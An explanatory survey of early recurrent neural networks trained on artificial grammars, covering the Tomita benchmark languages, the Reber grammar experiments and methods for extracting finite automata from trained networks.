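# Recurrent networks that learned grammars, and the automata extracted from them, 1989 to 2005

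## Grammars, finite automata and recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple numerical units that reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its previous activations back in as part of the next input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but has only a finite number of states. Between 1989 and 2005, several research groups trained small recurrent networks on strings from simple artificial grammars. They then tried to build, from each trained network, the automaton it seemed to have learned, a step called extraction.

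Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, traces both neural networks and automata theory to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on idealised nerve cells. In 1967 Marvin Minsky proved that any finite-state machine can be simulated by some neural network. He constructed the network by hand, which left open whether training on examples could produce one. Artificial grammars were well suited to testing this. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that learning a grammar forces a network to hold information for an indefinite time, while the symbols need no preprocessing.

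### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings. The running example is odd parity, the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. It includes 1, 10 and 0111 but not 0, 11 or the empty string.

A grammar defines a language through rewriting rules. In a regular grammar, every rule replaces a variable with a single symbol or with a symbol followed by one variable. Odd parity needs two variables, E for "even so far" and O for "odd so far", and six rules: E → 0E, E → 1O, E → 1, O → 0O, O → 1E and O → 0. Starting from E, the rules produce the string 1011 in four steps: 1O, 10O, 101E, 1011.

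A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, decides whether a string belongs to a language. It consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The DFA for odd parity fits in a small table.

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepts if the string ends here |
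|---|---|---|---|
| E (start) | E | O | no |
| O | O | E | yes |

Given the string 1011, the machine goes from E to O, stays in O, returns to E and ends in O, so it accepts. Its states match the grammar's variables, and its transitions match the rules. More generally, regular grammars generate exactly the languages that DFAs recognise, which are called regular languages.

Some automata also have a trap state, a rejecting state that no further symbol can leave. Forcada gives the example of a four-state machine that accepts every string without three 0s in a row. Three of its states count the most recent 0s, and the fourth is a trap that the machine enters at the third 0. (This language is also one of the seven that Tomita published in 1982 and that later experimenters adopted as a standard test.)

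A DFA can have more states than its language requires. Suppose a machine counts 1s modulo four, with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and accepts in states 1 and 3. It recognises odd parity, but with twice as many states as it needs. Trevisan and Williams (2017), in *Notes on State Minimization*, call two states equivalent if every possible continuation of the string is either accepted from both or rejected from both. States 0 and 2 are equivalent, and so are 1 and 3.

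Their procedure for removing surplus states starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. It splits a group whenever some symbol sends two of its members into different groups, and it stops when no more splits are possible. Each remaining group becomes one state, and the procedure discards states that no string can reach. In the modulo-four machine, the two initial groups never split, because a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 sends both members of each group into the other. The result is the two-state table above. One state would be too few, because the machine must classify the empty string and the string 1 differently.

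The minimal automaton for a language is the DFA with the fewest states that recognises it. It is unique apart from the names of its states (Har-Peled, 2020, *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*). Extraction relies heavily on this uniqueness because two networks may yield automata of very different sizes for the same language, and an experimenter has to minimise both to see that they are equivalent.

The context-free languages are the next class up from the regular languages. Their grammars still replace one variable at a time, but can put any mixture of symbols and variables in its place. The usual example is the language of balanced parentheses, generated by the rule S → (S)S and a rule that erases S. No DFA can recognise this language, because it would need a different state after each number k of opening parentheses, and k has no upper limit. The states must differ because k closing parentheses balance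 a run of k opening ones but no other run. Trevisan and Williams give the same argument for strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s. Recognising context-free languages in general takes a finite automaton with an unlimited stack for memory, though a counter is enough for a single kind of parenthesis.

### Two ways to update the state

At each moment a recurrent network has a state vector, the list of activations S_1, …, S_N of its N state units. Most experimenters gave each symbol its own input unit, so that when the network reads symbol k, the input I_k is 1 and all other inputs are 0. In a first-order network the state and the input contribute separately to a sum:

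S_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j W_ij S_j(t) + Σ_k V_ik I_k(t) + b_i )

Here W and V are adjustable weights, b_i is an adjustable constant, and g is usually the logistic function g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) popularized a network of this kind, the simple recurrent network. It copies its hidden activations into a set of context units, feeds them back in with the next symbol, and computes its output in a separate layer.

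A second-order network multiplies state and input instead:

S_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j,k W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t) )

Only one input is 1 at a time, so the terms for the other symbols vanish. Each symbol therefore has its own N-by-N array of weights, and reading the symbol applies that array to the state.

Parity shows how the weights W_ijk can encode a transition table. The network has two state units, one for E and one for O, and the state vector (1, 0) represents "even so far". W_ijk is +10 wherever the table sends state j on symbol k to state i, and −10 everywhere else. When the network in state (1, 0) reads a 1, only one product of state and input is nonzero, so the network in effect looks up the table entry for E and 1. Unit O receives +10 and takes the value g(10), about 0.99995, while unit E receives −10 and falls to about 0.00005.

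A first-order network cannot track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd if one of its state units also serves as the output. The output unit's input is the sum of a term that depends only on the state and a term that depends only on the symbol. From an even state, a 1 must switch the output on and a 0 must leave it off, so the symbol term must be larger for 1 than for 0. From an odd state, a 1 must switch the output off and a 0 must leave it on, which requires the opposite. No choice of weights meets both conditions, however many state units the network has.

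A separate output layer that reads the state, as in Elman's design, removes this limit. According to Forcada, Goudreau and colleagues proved in 1994 that first-order networks of threshold units with such a layer can represent any DFA if they use several units for some of its states. Parity needs only four units, one for each pair of previous state and current symbol, and the output layer switches on for "even, then 1" and "odd, then 0". A second-order network needs only as many units as the automaton has states.

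In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues wrote that the product form also makes state transitions "very easy to learn". Their evidence was thin, consisting of unpublished comparisons and preliminary results in which first-order networks converged less often and more slowly.

### Predicting the next symbol and classifying whole strings

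In the prediction task, the network reads a string from the grammar and predicts the next symbol after each one. Training uses only grammatical strings and gives the network an error signal at every step. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained their networks this way in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. To decide whether a string was grammatical, they rejected it as soon as it contained a symbol that the network had not predicted as possible.

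In the classification task, the network reads a whole string before the experimenter compares one output unit with the correct label, which is 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. Training therefore needs both grammatical and ungrammatical strings. Giles and colleagues considered this the harder task because training must correct every step from a single error at the end of the string. They added that the two tasks become equivalent if the training set labels every substring and presents the strings in alphabetical order.

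How much a network can learn from predicting the next symbol depends on the language. In odd parity, either a 0 or a 1 can follow any prefix of a valid string, so the next digit gives no information about the state. Only an end marker gives that information, because a string may end only when the number of 1s is odd. The grammars in the early prediction experiments were much more informative because most letters were illegal at most points.

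### How the weights are trained

All the main training methods of the period use gradient descent. The experimenter defines an error, such as half the squared difference between output and target, computes how the error would change with each weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This is harder in a recurrent network because the network reuses each weight at every symbol, and a weight's early effects reach the output only through all the later states.

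Backpropagation through time deals with this by unfolding the network. For a string of 20 symbols, it treats the network as 20 identical layers, one per symbol, passes the error backwards from the last layer to the first, and adds up the changes computed for each copy of a weight. The method is fast, but it has to store the activations for the entire string.

Real-time recurrent learning works forwards, keeping a record alongside the state vector of how sensitive each state unit is to each weight. At every symbol, the program updates this record with the weight's direct effect at the current step and its earlier effects, which arrive through the previous state. The method does not need to store the network's past states and inputs, and Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, stress that it can run while the network runs.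 Pearlmutter (1990), in *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculates that the computation per step grows as N⁴ for N state units. There are about N² weights and so N³ sensitivities, each of which takes about N operations to update. For ten units this means on the order of 10,000 operations per symbol, against about 100 for backpropagation through time. If the weights change only at the end of each string, the two methods compute the same gradient.

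Elman's networks usually learned from a truncated gradient. The training procedure treats the copied activations as fixed inputs and ignores how earlier weights produced them. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland state in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* that their network uses no backpropagation through time. The network can still carry information across many symbols, because the activations keep circulating, but training with a truncated gradient doesn't push it to preserve information that will become useful only later.

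These choices tended to go together. Cleeremans and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined first-order networks, prediction and truncated gradients. Giles and colleagues, like Watrous and Kuhn in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, combined second-order networks, classification and the full gradient. The architecture is therefore only one of several possible causes of differences between their results.

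### A continuum of states and a finite number of them

An automaton for odd parity has two states, while a network with two state units has a continuum of them, so two strings that put the automaton in the same state will normally leave the network with slightly different state vectors. In their first experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues found that the hidden activations of a very small network fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar, but that each group was further divided by the path that had led there. An automaton's state doesn't include that path, so we need to say in what sense a network can contain an automaton.

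Forcada, drawing on a 1996 paper by Casey, defines precisely when a network behaves as a finite automaton. Each state of the automaton must have its own region of the network's state space, and the regions must not overlap. The network must start in the region of the start state. From every point in a region, each symbol must lead into the region given by the transition table, and the output must be correct throughout. Under this definition, a state vector may carry information about the path that led to it, as long as it stays within the correct region.

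Whether the parity network above can keep its two states apart on long strings depends on the size of its weights. If the weights are ±H instead of ±10, and D is the activation of unit E minus that of unit O, then reading a 0 changes D to tanh(HD/2) and reading a 1 changes it to −tanh(HD/2). D starts at 1. With H = 10, its magnitude settles at about 0.9999 and stays there, however long the string. With H = 1, its magnitude falls to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.11 after the first three symbols, and is below 0.001 after ten. The sign is still correct, so the network still gives the right answers, but any slight asymmetry in the weights would soon outweigh so small a difference. Even with perfectly symmetric weights, a computer working to 16 digits loses the difference after roughly fifty symbols. The two states stay apart indefinitely only if H is greater than 2.

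The two networks classify short strings identically, and extraction may not distinguish them either. One common method, which a later section describes, divides each unit's range into equal intervals and treats the resulting boxes as states. With two intervals per unit, it recovers the correct two-state automaton from both networks. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) observe this weakness in real trained networks, whose performance can deteriorate on long strings, and attribute it to unstable internal states. Extraction can therefore produce a correct automaton from a network that will fail on long enough strings, so it is uncertain how far the automaton explains what the network does.

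## The seven Tomita languages as a test for learners

It is easiest to judge whether a network has learned a grammar, or whether an extracted automaton is the right one, when the correct automaton is already known. Many experimenters therefore used seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita had published. *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (Tomita, 1982) describes a program, not a neural network, that builds an automaton from example strings and refines it until it accepts all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

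### Tomita's search

Hill-climbing makes small random changes to a candidate solution and keeps only those that improve it. According to Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, Tomita's program started from a random automaton. Each mutation added, deleted or moved a transition, or switched a state between accepting and rejecting. In the first stage, the score was the number of positive examples accepted minus the number of negative examples accepted. The second stage reduced the number of states, then the number of transitions, while keeping every example correctly classified. The first stage took from 98 mutations (language 1) to 2,052 (language 3). Tomita also found the smallest automaton for each language by brute-force enumeration and confirmed that hill-climbing could reach it.

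Pollack writes that Tomita's search manipulated automata with nine states, whereas Watrous and Kuhn give a maximum of eight. Pollack notes that Tomita assumed a trap state that did not mutate, so the nine probably include this trap and the eight do not. This is unconfirmed because neither Pollack nor Watrous and Kuhn explain how they counted. The fixed trap also gave the search an advantage over a neural network, which has to learn from the rejected strings that some errors are permanent.

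Tomita picked the training strings by hand to agree with the seven languages he had in mind. Each set has between 15 and 24 strings, not counting the empty string, and the longest string has 18 symbols. Pollack thought the difficulty of the test came from these "arbitrary and impoverished data sets" and not from the languages.

### The languages

The table gives the size of each minimal automaton, including any trap state, and how many of the 1,024 strings of length 10 it accepts. The empty string belongs to all seven languages.

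| No. | Strings in the language | States | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 | 111 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 1010 | 101 | 1 |
| 3 | No odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 100 | 1000 | 274 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 4 | 00100 | 10001 | 504 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 0101 | 0111 | 512 |
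| 6 | Number of 1s minus number of 0s divisible by 3 | 3 | 10111 | 101 | 342 |
| 7 | At most four runs, in the order 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s, any of which may be missing | 5 | 00110011 | 1010 | 176 |

Language 5 has two definitions. Pollack, like Watrous and Kuhn, requires the number of 01 pairs plus the number of 10 pairs to be even. Later authors usually require an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The definitions agree if the pairs do not overlap, so that 0101 splits into 01 and 01. A pair 00 or 11 does not change whether the counts of 0s and 1s are even or odd, while a pair 01 or 10 changes both. In a string of even length, both counts are therefore even exactly when the number of mixed pairs is even. A string of odd length has a symbol left over and cannot qualify. Overlapping pairs would give a different language, because 0101 would then contain 01, 10 and 01, an odd number of mixed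 pairs, yet it is one of Tomita's accepted examples.

The definitions of language 3 do not agree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, require the run of 0s after any odd-length run of 1s to have even length. This restricts only the next run of 0s, whereas Watrous and Kuhn forbid an odd run of 0s anywhere later in the string. The shortest string on which the two versions differ is 100110, which the 2017 version accepts because two 0s follow the single 1, and Watrous and Kuhn's version rejects because the string ends in an odd run of 0s. Both versions have five-state minimal automata, but the 2017 version accepts 312 strings of length 10 instead of 274. Tomita's examples show that he meant Watrous and Kuhn's version, because two of his twelve rejected strings, 0111001101 and 11011100110, are valid under the 2017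 wording. A network that learned his examples perfectly would therefore make errors on a test set built from the 2017 definition.

### The same languages with different data

Results on "the Tomita grammars" may come from very different training sets. Some experimenters used Tomita's own strings. By Watrous and Kuhn's count, his set for language 4 contains only 17 of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less, but his sets for languages 1 and 2 contain nearly all the short valid strings. Even the experiments that used his strings differed slightly. Watrous and Kuhn included the empty string, while Pollack left it out and had to add two rejected strings to the set for language 2.

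With so few strings, a wrong answer on a new string is hard to interpret. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, point out that there are infinitely many equally valid ways to generalise from finite training data. Tomita's second stage explicitly favoured small automata, but gradient descent on a network's weights does not, so a network may fit every example and still learn a language that Tomita did not intend.

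Other experimenters generated much larger sets. In 2017 Wang and colleagues drew strings of 3 to 15 symbols for every language and divided them into training and test sets. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 37% of the strings they generated for languages 3 to 6, which were at most 12 symbols long. Sets this large rule out most alternative languages, so they test whether a network can learn the intended one. Tomita's strings leave more alternatives open, so they also test which language a network settles on.

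The choice of string lengths can change which automaton is correct. The 2017 experiments excluded strings shorter than three symbols, and Wang and colleagues found that some extracted automata encoded both the grammar and this limit. The automata for languages 3, 4 and 7 had six, five and seven states, instead of five, four and five. Anyone who compared only the numbers of states would count these automata as failures, although they fitted the data exactly.

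### How class balance affects accuracy

On a test of all strings of length 10, a program that rejects every string scores 99.9% on languages 1 and 2, 83% on language 7, 73% on language 3, 67% on language 6, 51% on language 4 and 50% on language 5. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of valid strings in the test. Watrous and Kuhn's best small network for language 5 correctly classified 66.8% of all strings up to length 10, but rejecting every string would have scored 66.6%.

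These proportions also change with length. Language 5 has no valid strings of odd length and accepts half of all strings of any even length above zero. Language 6 stays close to one third. In language 4, the number of valid strings grows by a factor of only about 1.84 per symbol, while the number of all strings doubles. The valid share therefore falls from 49% at length 10 to 21% at length 20, 1.7% at length 50, and about six in a hundred million at length 200.

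In 2017 Wang and colleagues used test sets of 100,000 strings, with lengths up to 200, that kept the natural proportions of valid and invalid strings. For language 4, a sample of this size at length 200 would almost certainly contain no valid strings, so a machine that rejected everything would score perfectly. They trained two small networks, on languages 3 and 4, that classified all the short test strings correctly, but the automata they extracted were incorrect and scored 93% and 98% on the same strings. As the test strings grew longer, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the incorrect automata define languages close to the intended ones, so they rightly reject many of the invalid strings, which make up a growing share of the longer tests. Their result shows that the automata were good at rejecting long random strings, but it is weak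 evidence that they handled long valid strings better than the networks did.

The same imbalance limits what long random strings can show about stability. Five of the languages have a trap state, and a random string usually enters it early, after 14 symbols on average in language 4. From then on the correct answer is always to reject, so a network has to hold only one state steady. Languages 5 and 6 have no trap state, so a network must distinguish all their states until the last symbol. A demanding test of the five languages with a trap state requires long valid strings, such as the string of 100 ones that Watrous and Kuhn used for language 1.

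Experimenters can avoid the problem by sampling the two classes separately. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) describes a program that generates strings by simulating each language's automaton. For language 4, the program blocks the transition into the trap state, which guarantees a valid string. Languages 5 and 6 have no transition to block, so the program draws five candidates for each valid string it needs in language 5 and four for each in language 6. This leaves a small margin, since about one in four strings is valid in language 5 across all lengths, and about one in three in language 6.

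### Which languages are hardest

Tomita's search needed the most mutations for languages 3 and 5 (2,052 and 1,768). It needed 442 for language 4 and only 277 for language 6. Pollack's networks, trained on nearly the same strings, had the most trouble with languages 6 and 2. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the learner as well as the language.

In their 2018 study, Wang and colleagues looked for a measure that depends only on the language. They imagine all strings of length N in random order and count how often two neighbours have different labels. If a share r of the strings is valid, the expected count is roughly 2r(1 − r) × 2^N. Their entropy H describes how fast this count grows:

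H = 1 + lim sup (1/N) log₂(r(1 − r)), as N goes to infinity

H is 1 if valid strings keep a constant share of the total, and 0 if their number grows only as a power of N. If their number grows as b^N, with b between 1 and 2, H equals log₂ b, which is about 0.88 for language 4. By this measure, languages 1, 2 and 7 are in the easiest class, 3 and 4 in the middle, and 5 and 6 in the hardest.

Their second measure is the average number of symbols that must change to turn a valid string into an invalid one, or the reverse. At length 14 this edit distance is 4.00 for languages 1 and 2, 1.75 for language 7, 1.30 for language 3 and 1.22 for language 4. For languages 5 and 6 it is 1.00, so a network that overlooks a single symbol can get the answer wrong. At practical lengths, edit distance separates the middle and hardest classes better than entropy, which at length 14 is 0.92 for language 4, 0.93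 for language 5 and 0.92 for language 6.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata*, showed how to read the same classes from the minimal automaton. They write its transition tables for 0 and 1 as matrices, add them, and look for a 2 on the diagonal. A 2 marks an absorbing state, which the automaton cannot leave on either symbol. Each of the five easier languages has one such trap state, so its automaton can often reject a string before it ends, while languages 5 and 6 have none. The eigenvalues of the summed matrix separate the easiest class from the middle one.

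In their 2018 study, Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of recurrent network to test the ranking. These were Elman's design, second-order networks, a related multiplicative design, and two newer designs, LSTM and GRU, with gates that control what the network remembers. They trained each kind from ten random starting states on every language until it classified the whole training set correctly. They then extracted automata by grouping the state vectors into 3 to 15 clusters, which gave 130 automata per design and language. For languages 5 and 6, they extracted the correct automaton only from the second-order and multiplicative networks. For the other designs, the average accuracy of the extracted automata fell as entropy rose.

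Part of this trend may come from class balance. The low-entropy languages have very few valid strings, so even a poor automaton can score well on them. For language 2, the automata extracted from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate, but only about 10% were correct. The share of correct automata followed the entropy ranking much less closely than average accuracy did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between languages 1 and 2, which have the same entropy, to language 2's larger automaton and more complicated transitions.

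Entropy does not reflect the number of states. Odd parity has the maximum entropy of 1, like languages 5 and 6, although its automaton has only two states. Still, the 2017 experiments on second-order networks support the view that languages without a trap take longer to learn. The correct automaton could be extracted after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) for language 4 and 20 for language 3, but only after 640 for language 5.

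### Strengths, limits and later use

The main argument for the test is that the correct automata are known. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that with real-world data it is often unclear which automaton is correct, or whether any automaton describes the data. With a Tomita language, an experimenter can compare an extracted automaton with the true one state by state and label test strings of any length. The strings also need no feature extraction, so a failure cannot come from a poor encoding of images or sounds. Pollack used Tomita's published examples partly because researchers who design their own data can keep refining them until their method works.

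The main argument against using the Tomita languages as a test is that they are too small. None needs more than five states or two symbols. With five states and two symbols, there are 5^10 transition tables and 2^5 ways to choose the accepting states. This gives about 312 million automata, many of which differ only in the names of their states. A computer can search them all, and Tomita's brute-force enumeration found the right automata in 1982. Success on the set is therefore weak evidence that a learner can handle larger problems. For example, Wang and colleagues note that extracting an automaton by repeatedly querying a network becomes extremely slow when the alphabet is large, which tests on two-symbol languages cannot reveal.

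Larger tests now supplement the set. The Abbadingo competition of the late 1990s used target automata with up to about 500 states. In 2019 Wang and colleagues added two languages with four-letter alphabets. One forbids certain blocks of adjacent letters, such as aaaa, and needs an automaton with seven states. The other forbids the letters abbaabba from appearing in that order, even with other letters in between, and needs eight states. Wang and colleagues also took twenty problems with 50-symbol alphabets from STAMINA, a competition in learning automata from examples.

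Researchers still use the seven languages to compare methods. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) first applies a new extraction method to them, to compare it with earlier work, and then introduces "Tomita 2.0", seven languages over sequences of decimal numbers. The first accepts only sequences of numbers between 0 and 10. The new alphabet is unlimited, but the automata have the same shapes and numbers of states as Tomita's. The 2026 work on log-depth recurrent units uses the original languages to test generalisation to longer strings, and lists them among its simpler tasks.

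## Simple recurrent networks trained on the Reber grammar

The best-known early prediction experiments used a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967 to study how people pick up rules they cannot state. In studies like Reber's, people memorise letter strings, learn only afterwards that rules governed the order of the letters, and then judge whether new strings follow those rules. They are typically right about 65% of the time. Cleeremans and colleagues asked whether a simple recurrent network could learn the same grammar from examples, and whether its hidden activations would match the grammar's states.

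### The grammar and the prediction task

The grammar is a diagram of six nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with one of the letters T, P, S, X and V. A string starts with the marker B at node 0, gains a letter for each arrow on its path, and ends with the marker E at node 5.

| Node | What can come next |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to node 1, or P to node 2 |
| 1 | S back to node 1, or X to node 3 |
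| 2 | T back to node 2, or V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2, or S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, or V to node 5 |
| 5 | End marker E |

BTXSE and BPTVVE are two of the shorter strings. Each letter labels two arcs that lead to different nodes, so the current letter alone does not determine what may follow. After BTX the next letter must be X or S, but after BTXX it must be T or V. No two nodes allow the same set of continuations, so the minimal automaton has these six states and a trap state.

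Cleeremans and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters. They generated the strings from the Reber grammar by choosing between the two arcs at each node with equal probability.

Because two letters are possible at most points, the network cannot predict the next one with certainty. If a letter follows with probability p and its output unit has activation a, the expected squared error is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a². The derivative with respect to a is 2a − 2p, so the error is smallest when a equals p. When two letters are legal and equally likely, a perfectly trained network would therefore give each an activation of 0.5 and every other letter 0.

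Cleeremans and colleagues rejected a string at the first symbol whose output activation was 0.3 or lower. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, a longer account of the same work, explain that the activations of legal letters sometimes fell as low as 0.3. They attribute the low values to momentum, the part of the learning rule that carries over some of the previous weight change.

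### Test results

The network made no errors in three tests. About 0.3% of 70,000 random strings were grammatical, and the network accepted all of these and rejected the rest. It also accepted all of 20,000 strings generated from the grammar. In a set of strings more than 100 letters long, it predicted every legal successor at each step and no other letter. The 1991 paper also reports no errors on 130,000 random strings, of which 260 were grammatical.

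Most of the random strings were easy to reject. Only two of the six symbols are legal at the start, so two thirds of random strings fail at the first letter, and fewer than one in 200 remain legal for five letters. The 20,000 grammatical strings could not reveal illegal predictions, because a network that always predicted every letter would have accepted them too. The very long strings were a better test because they could reveal both illegal predictions and failures to predict legal letters. One of them included long runs of S and T and many repetitions of VPX, so the network's states must have stayed distinct for at least that long.

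It is unclear how reliably training produced such a network. Fahlman notes in *The Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Architecture* (1991) that these were the best results obtained, not averages over several runs. The amount of training is also uncertain. In their technical report *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland describe training on 200,000 strings and mention that another run reached the same standard after 60,000. Their 1991 paper gives 60,000 in its text, but it prints the same activations as the technical report and labels its cluster diagram with 200,000, so the network it analyses was probably the one trained on 200,000 strings.

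### Reading states from clusters

To find out what the hidden units represented, Cleeremans and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which arranges items in a tree according to their similarity. The analysis had four steps:

1. They ran the trained network on a small random set of grammatical strings and recorded the state vector after every letter. In the 1991 paper, for example, the vector is (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) after BT, (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) after BTX and (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) after BTXX.
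2. They computed the distance between every pair of vectors. The vectors after BTX and BTXX are 0.69 apart, although the network has just read an X in both cases.
3. A program grouped nearby vectors into small clusters and similar clusters into larger ones. In the resulting tree, longer links mean greater differences.
4. They labelled each vector with the string that had produced it and compared the clusters with the nodes of the grammar.

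The main clusters matched the nodes. One, for example, contained only vectors from strings that had reached node 5, whether the last letter was V or S. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that the context units represented the current node, and that the network combined this with the next letter to determine the next node, much as a finite automaton does.

Part of this match follows from the task. Nodes 0, 2, 4 and 5 each have their own set of legal successors, so a network that predicts well needs different hidden activations for them just to produce different outputs. Only nodes 1 and 3 share the same successors, S and X, but they differ in what can happen later. Separate clusters for these two nodes are therefore the best evidence that the network represented states and not only its next prediction. The vectors after BT (node 1) and BTX (node 3) are 0.66 apart, although the network predicts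 S and X after both. In other runs, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that three-unit networks sometimes developed almost identical activations for nodes 1 and 3 and then could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

Cleeremans and colleagues did not extract a full automaton. They did not check whether each letter moved every vector in one cluster to the same next cluster, or build a transition table that could be run on new strings, so they had no measure of fidelity. They also knew the grammar when they decided which branches of the tree counted as states. Clusters alone are weak evidence because even untrained networks produce them, a problem that John Kolen later developed into a general objection to extraction.

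They also did not intervene on the hidden activations. They could have replaced the state vector in the middle of a string with another from the same cluster, which should leave the later predictions unchanged, or with one from a different cluster, which should change the predictions to fit the new node. Without such a test, the clusters show only that the activations were correlated with the nodes. The perfect predictions make it likely that the network used this information, but they do not show that it used the clusters as units.

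### More hidden units and graded states

The match between clusters and nodes depended on the size of the network. A network with 15 hidden units needed only 20,000 training strings to pass the same tests, but nodes 4 and 5 were the only ones with a single cluster each. The vectors for nodes 1, 2 and 3 fell into separate clusters according to the arc that had led to the node. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called the close match in the three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule".

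The number of output units helps to explain the difference. Each of the seven output units computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations. With three hidden units, almost any change in the activations alters at least one of these sums, but with fifteen, the activations can vary in at least eight independent directions without affecting any of them. A larger network can therefore keep information about the path without making its next prediction worse.

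A network can split a node into several clusters and still implement the automaton. If every arc into nodes 1, 2 and 3 has its own cluster, these nodes account for seven clusters instead of three. An automaton with a state for each cluster would still recognise the Reber language, and minimisation would merge the extra states. The larger network may have implemented a bigger automaton than necessary, but Servan-Schreiber and colleagues did not extract one to find out.

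Within the three-unit network's clusters, strings were further grouped by path. At node 5, for example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate groups. These smaller differences did not improve the predictions, so training did not favor them. They arose from the recurrent design itself, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found similar subdivisions in an untrained network.

A network can learn to use these differences when the task requires it. In another experiment, strings were limited to eight letters, not counting the markers, which left 43 legal strings. A network with 15 hidden units trained on 21 of them. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be P or V, and the network gave them activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, only V fits within the limit, and the activations were 0.02 and 0.97. The two strings differ only by one S several letters earlier. The network made 165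 predictions on the 22 strings left out of training. It predicted a wrong letter in 10 cases and missed one of two possible letters in 10 others.

This sensitivity to the past developed gradually. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network on all 43 strings and tested it every 50 epochs. They compared its outputs with the best possible predictions from the last letter, the last two letters, and so on, up to the last six. Before training, the outputs were closest to the overall letter frequencies. After 50 and 100 epochs, they were closest to the predictions from one letter, and with further training, to predictions from more and more letters.

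Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proposed the name "graded state machine" for a network of this kind. Its state vector can represent the current node by its approximate position and the earlier path by small shifts around that position, so two states can be partly alike, whereas the states of an ordinary automaton are either the same or different. The researchers suggested that such machines were in some ways more powerful than finite automata, but their tasks did not go beyond regular languages. The length-limited language is finite, so a DFA can recognise it by tracking the node and the number of letters read. The advantage of graded states is that the network can share more between similar situations, not that it can recognise more languages.

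### The embedded Reber grammar

A harder version, the embedded Reber grammar, required the network to retain a string's first letter until the end. Each string begins with T or P, continues with a string from an inner copy of the Reber grammar, and ends with the letter it began with. Cleeremans and colleagues compared this to number agreement in English, where "dog" or "dogs" determines the form of a later verb, even after an embedded clause. Elman studied that problem with networks trained on sentences.

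When the inner grammar had the same probabilities after T as after P, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both possible final letters, regardless of the first, after reading 2.4 million letters. Cleeremans and colleagues then gave the inner arcs slightly different probabilities depending on the first letter. The same inner strings remained possible, but some were more common after T and others after P. On test strings without this bias, the network now predicted the correct final letter in 66.9% of cases and the wrong one in 11.3%, and favoured neither in the rest. Accuracy was high for short inner strings but fell to chance at seven letters.

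In their 1991 paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report much better results after removing the two loops from the inner grammar, which made the task easier and left half of the inner strings only three letters long. Trained on 900,000 strings with equal probabilities, the network was right in 75% of cases and wrong in 6.3%. When trained with biased probabilities, it was right in every case, again when tested on strings without the bias.

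The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the biased training strings were also shorter, averaging 5.8 letters instead of 6.5, which may account for some of the gain. According to the paper, the X arc out of node 3 after an initial T and the P arc out of node 4 after an initial P each had a probability of 0.8. The stated probabilities are probably reversed, because 0.8 would give an average length of about 7.6 letters, while 0.2 would give 5.75.

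Still, there is good reason to expect a bias to help, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues illustrate with the strings PSSSP and TSSST. To predict the last letter, the network must keep its state vectors for the two strings different through all three S's. But the correct predictions until the last letter are the same in both strings, and backpropagation tends to make state vectors alike when they should produce the same output. Reading the same letter repeatedly also pulls the vectors towards a common fixed point. Training with truncated gradients does not directly counter either effect.

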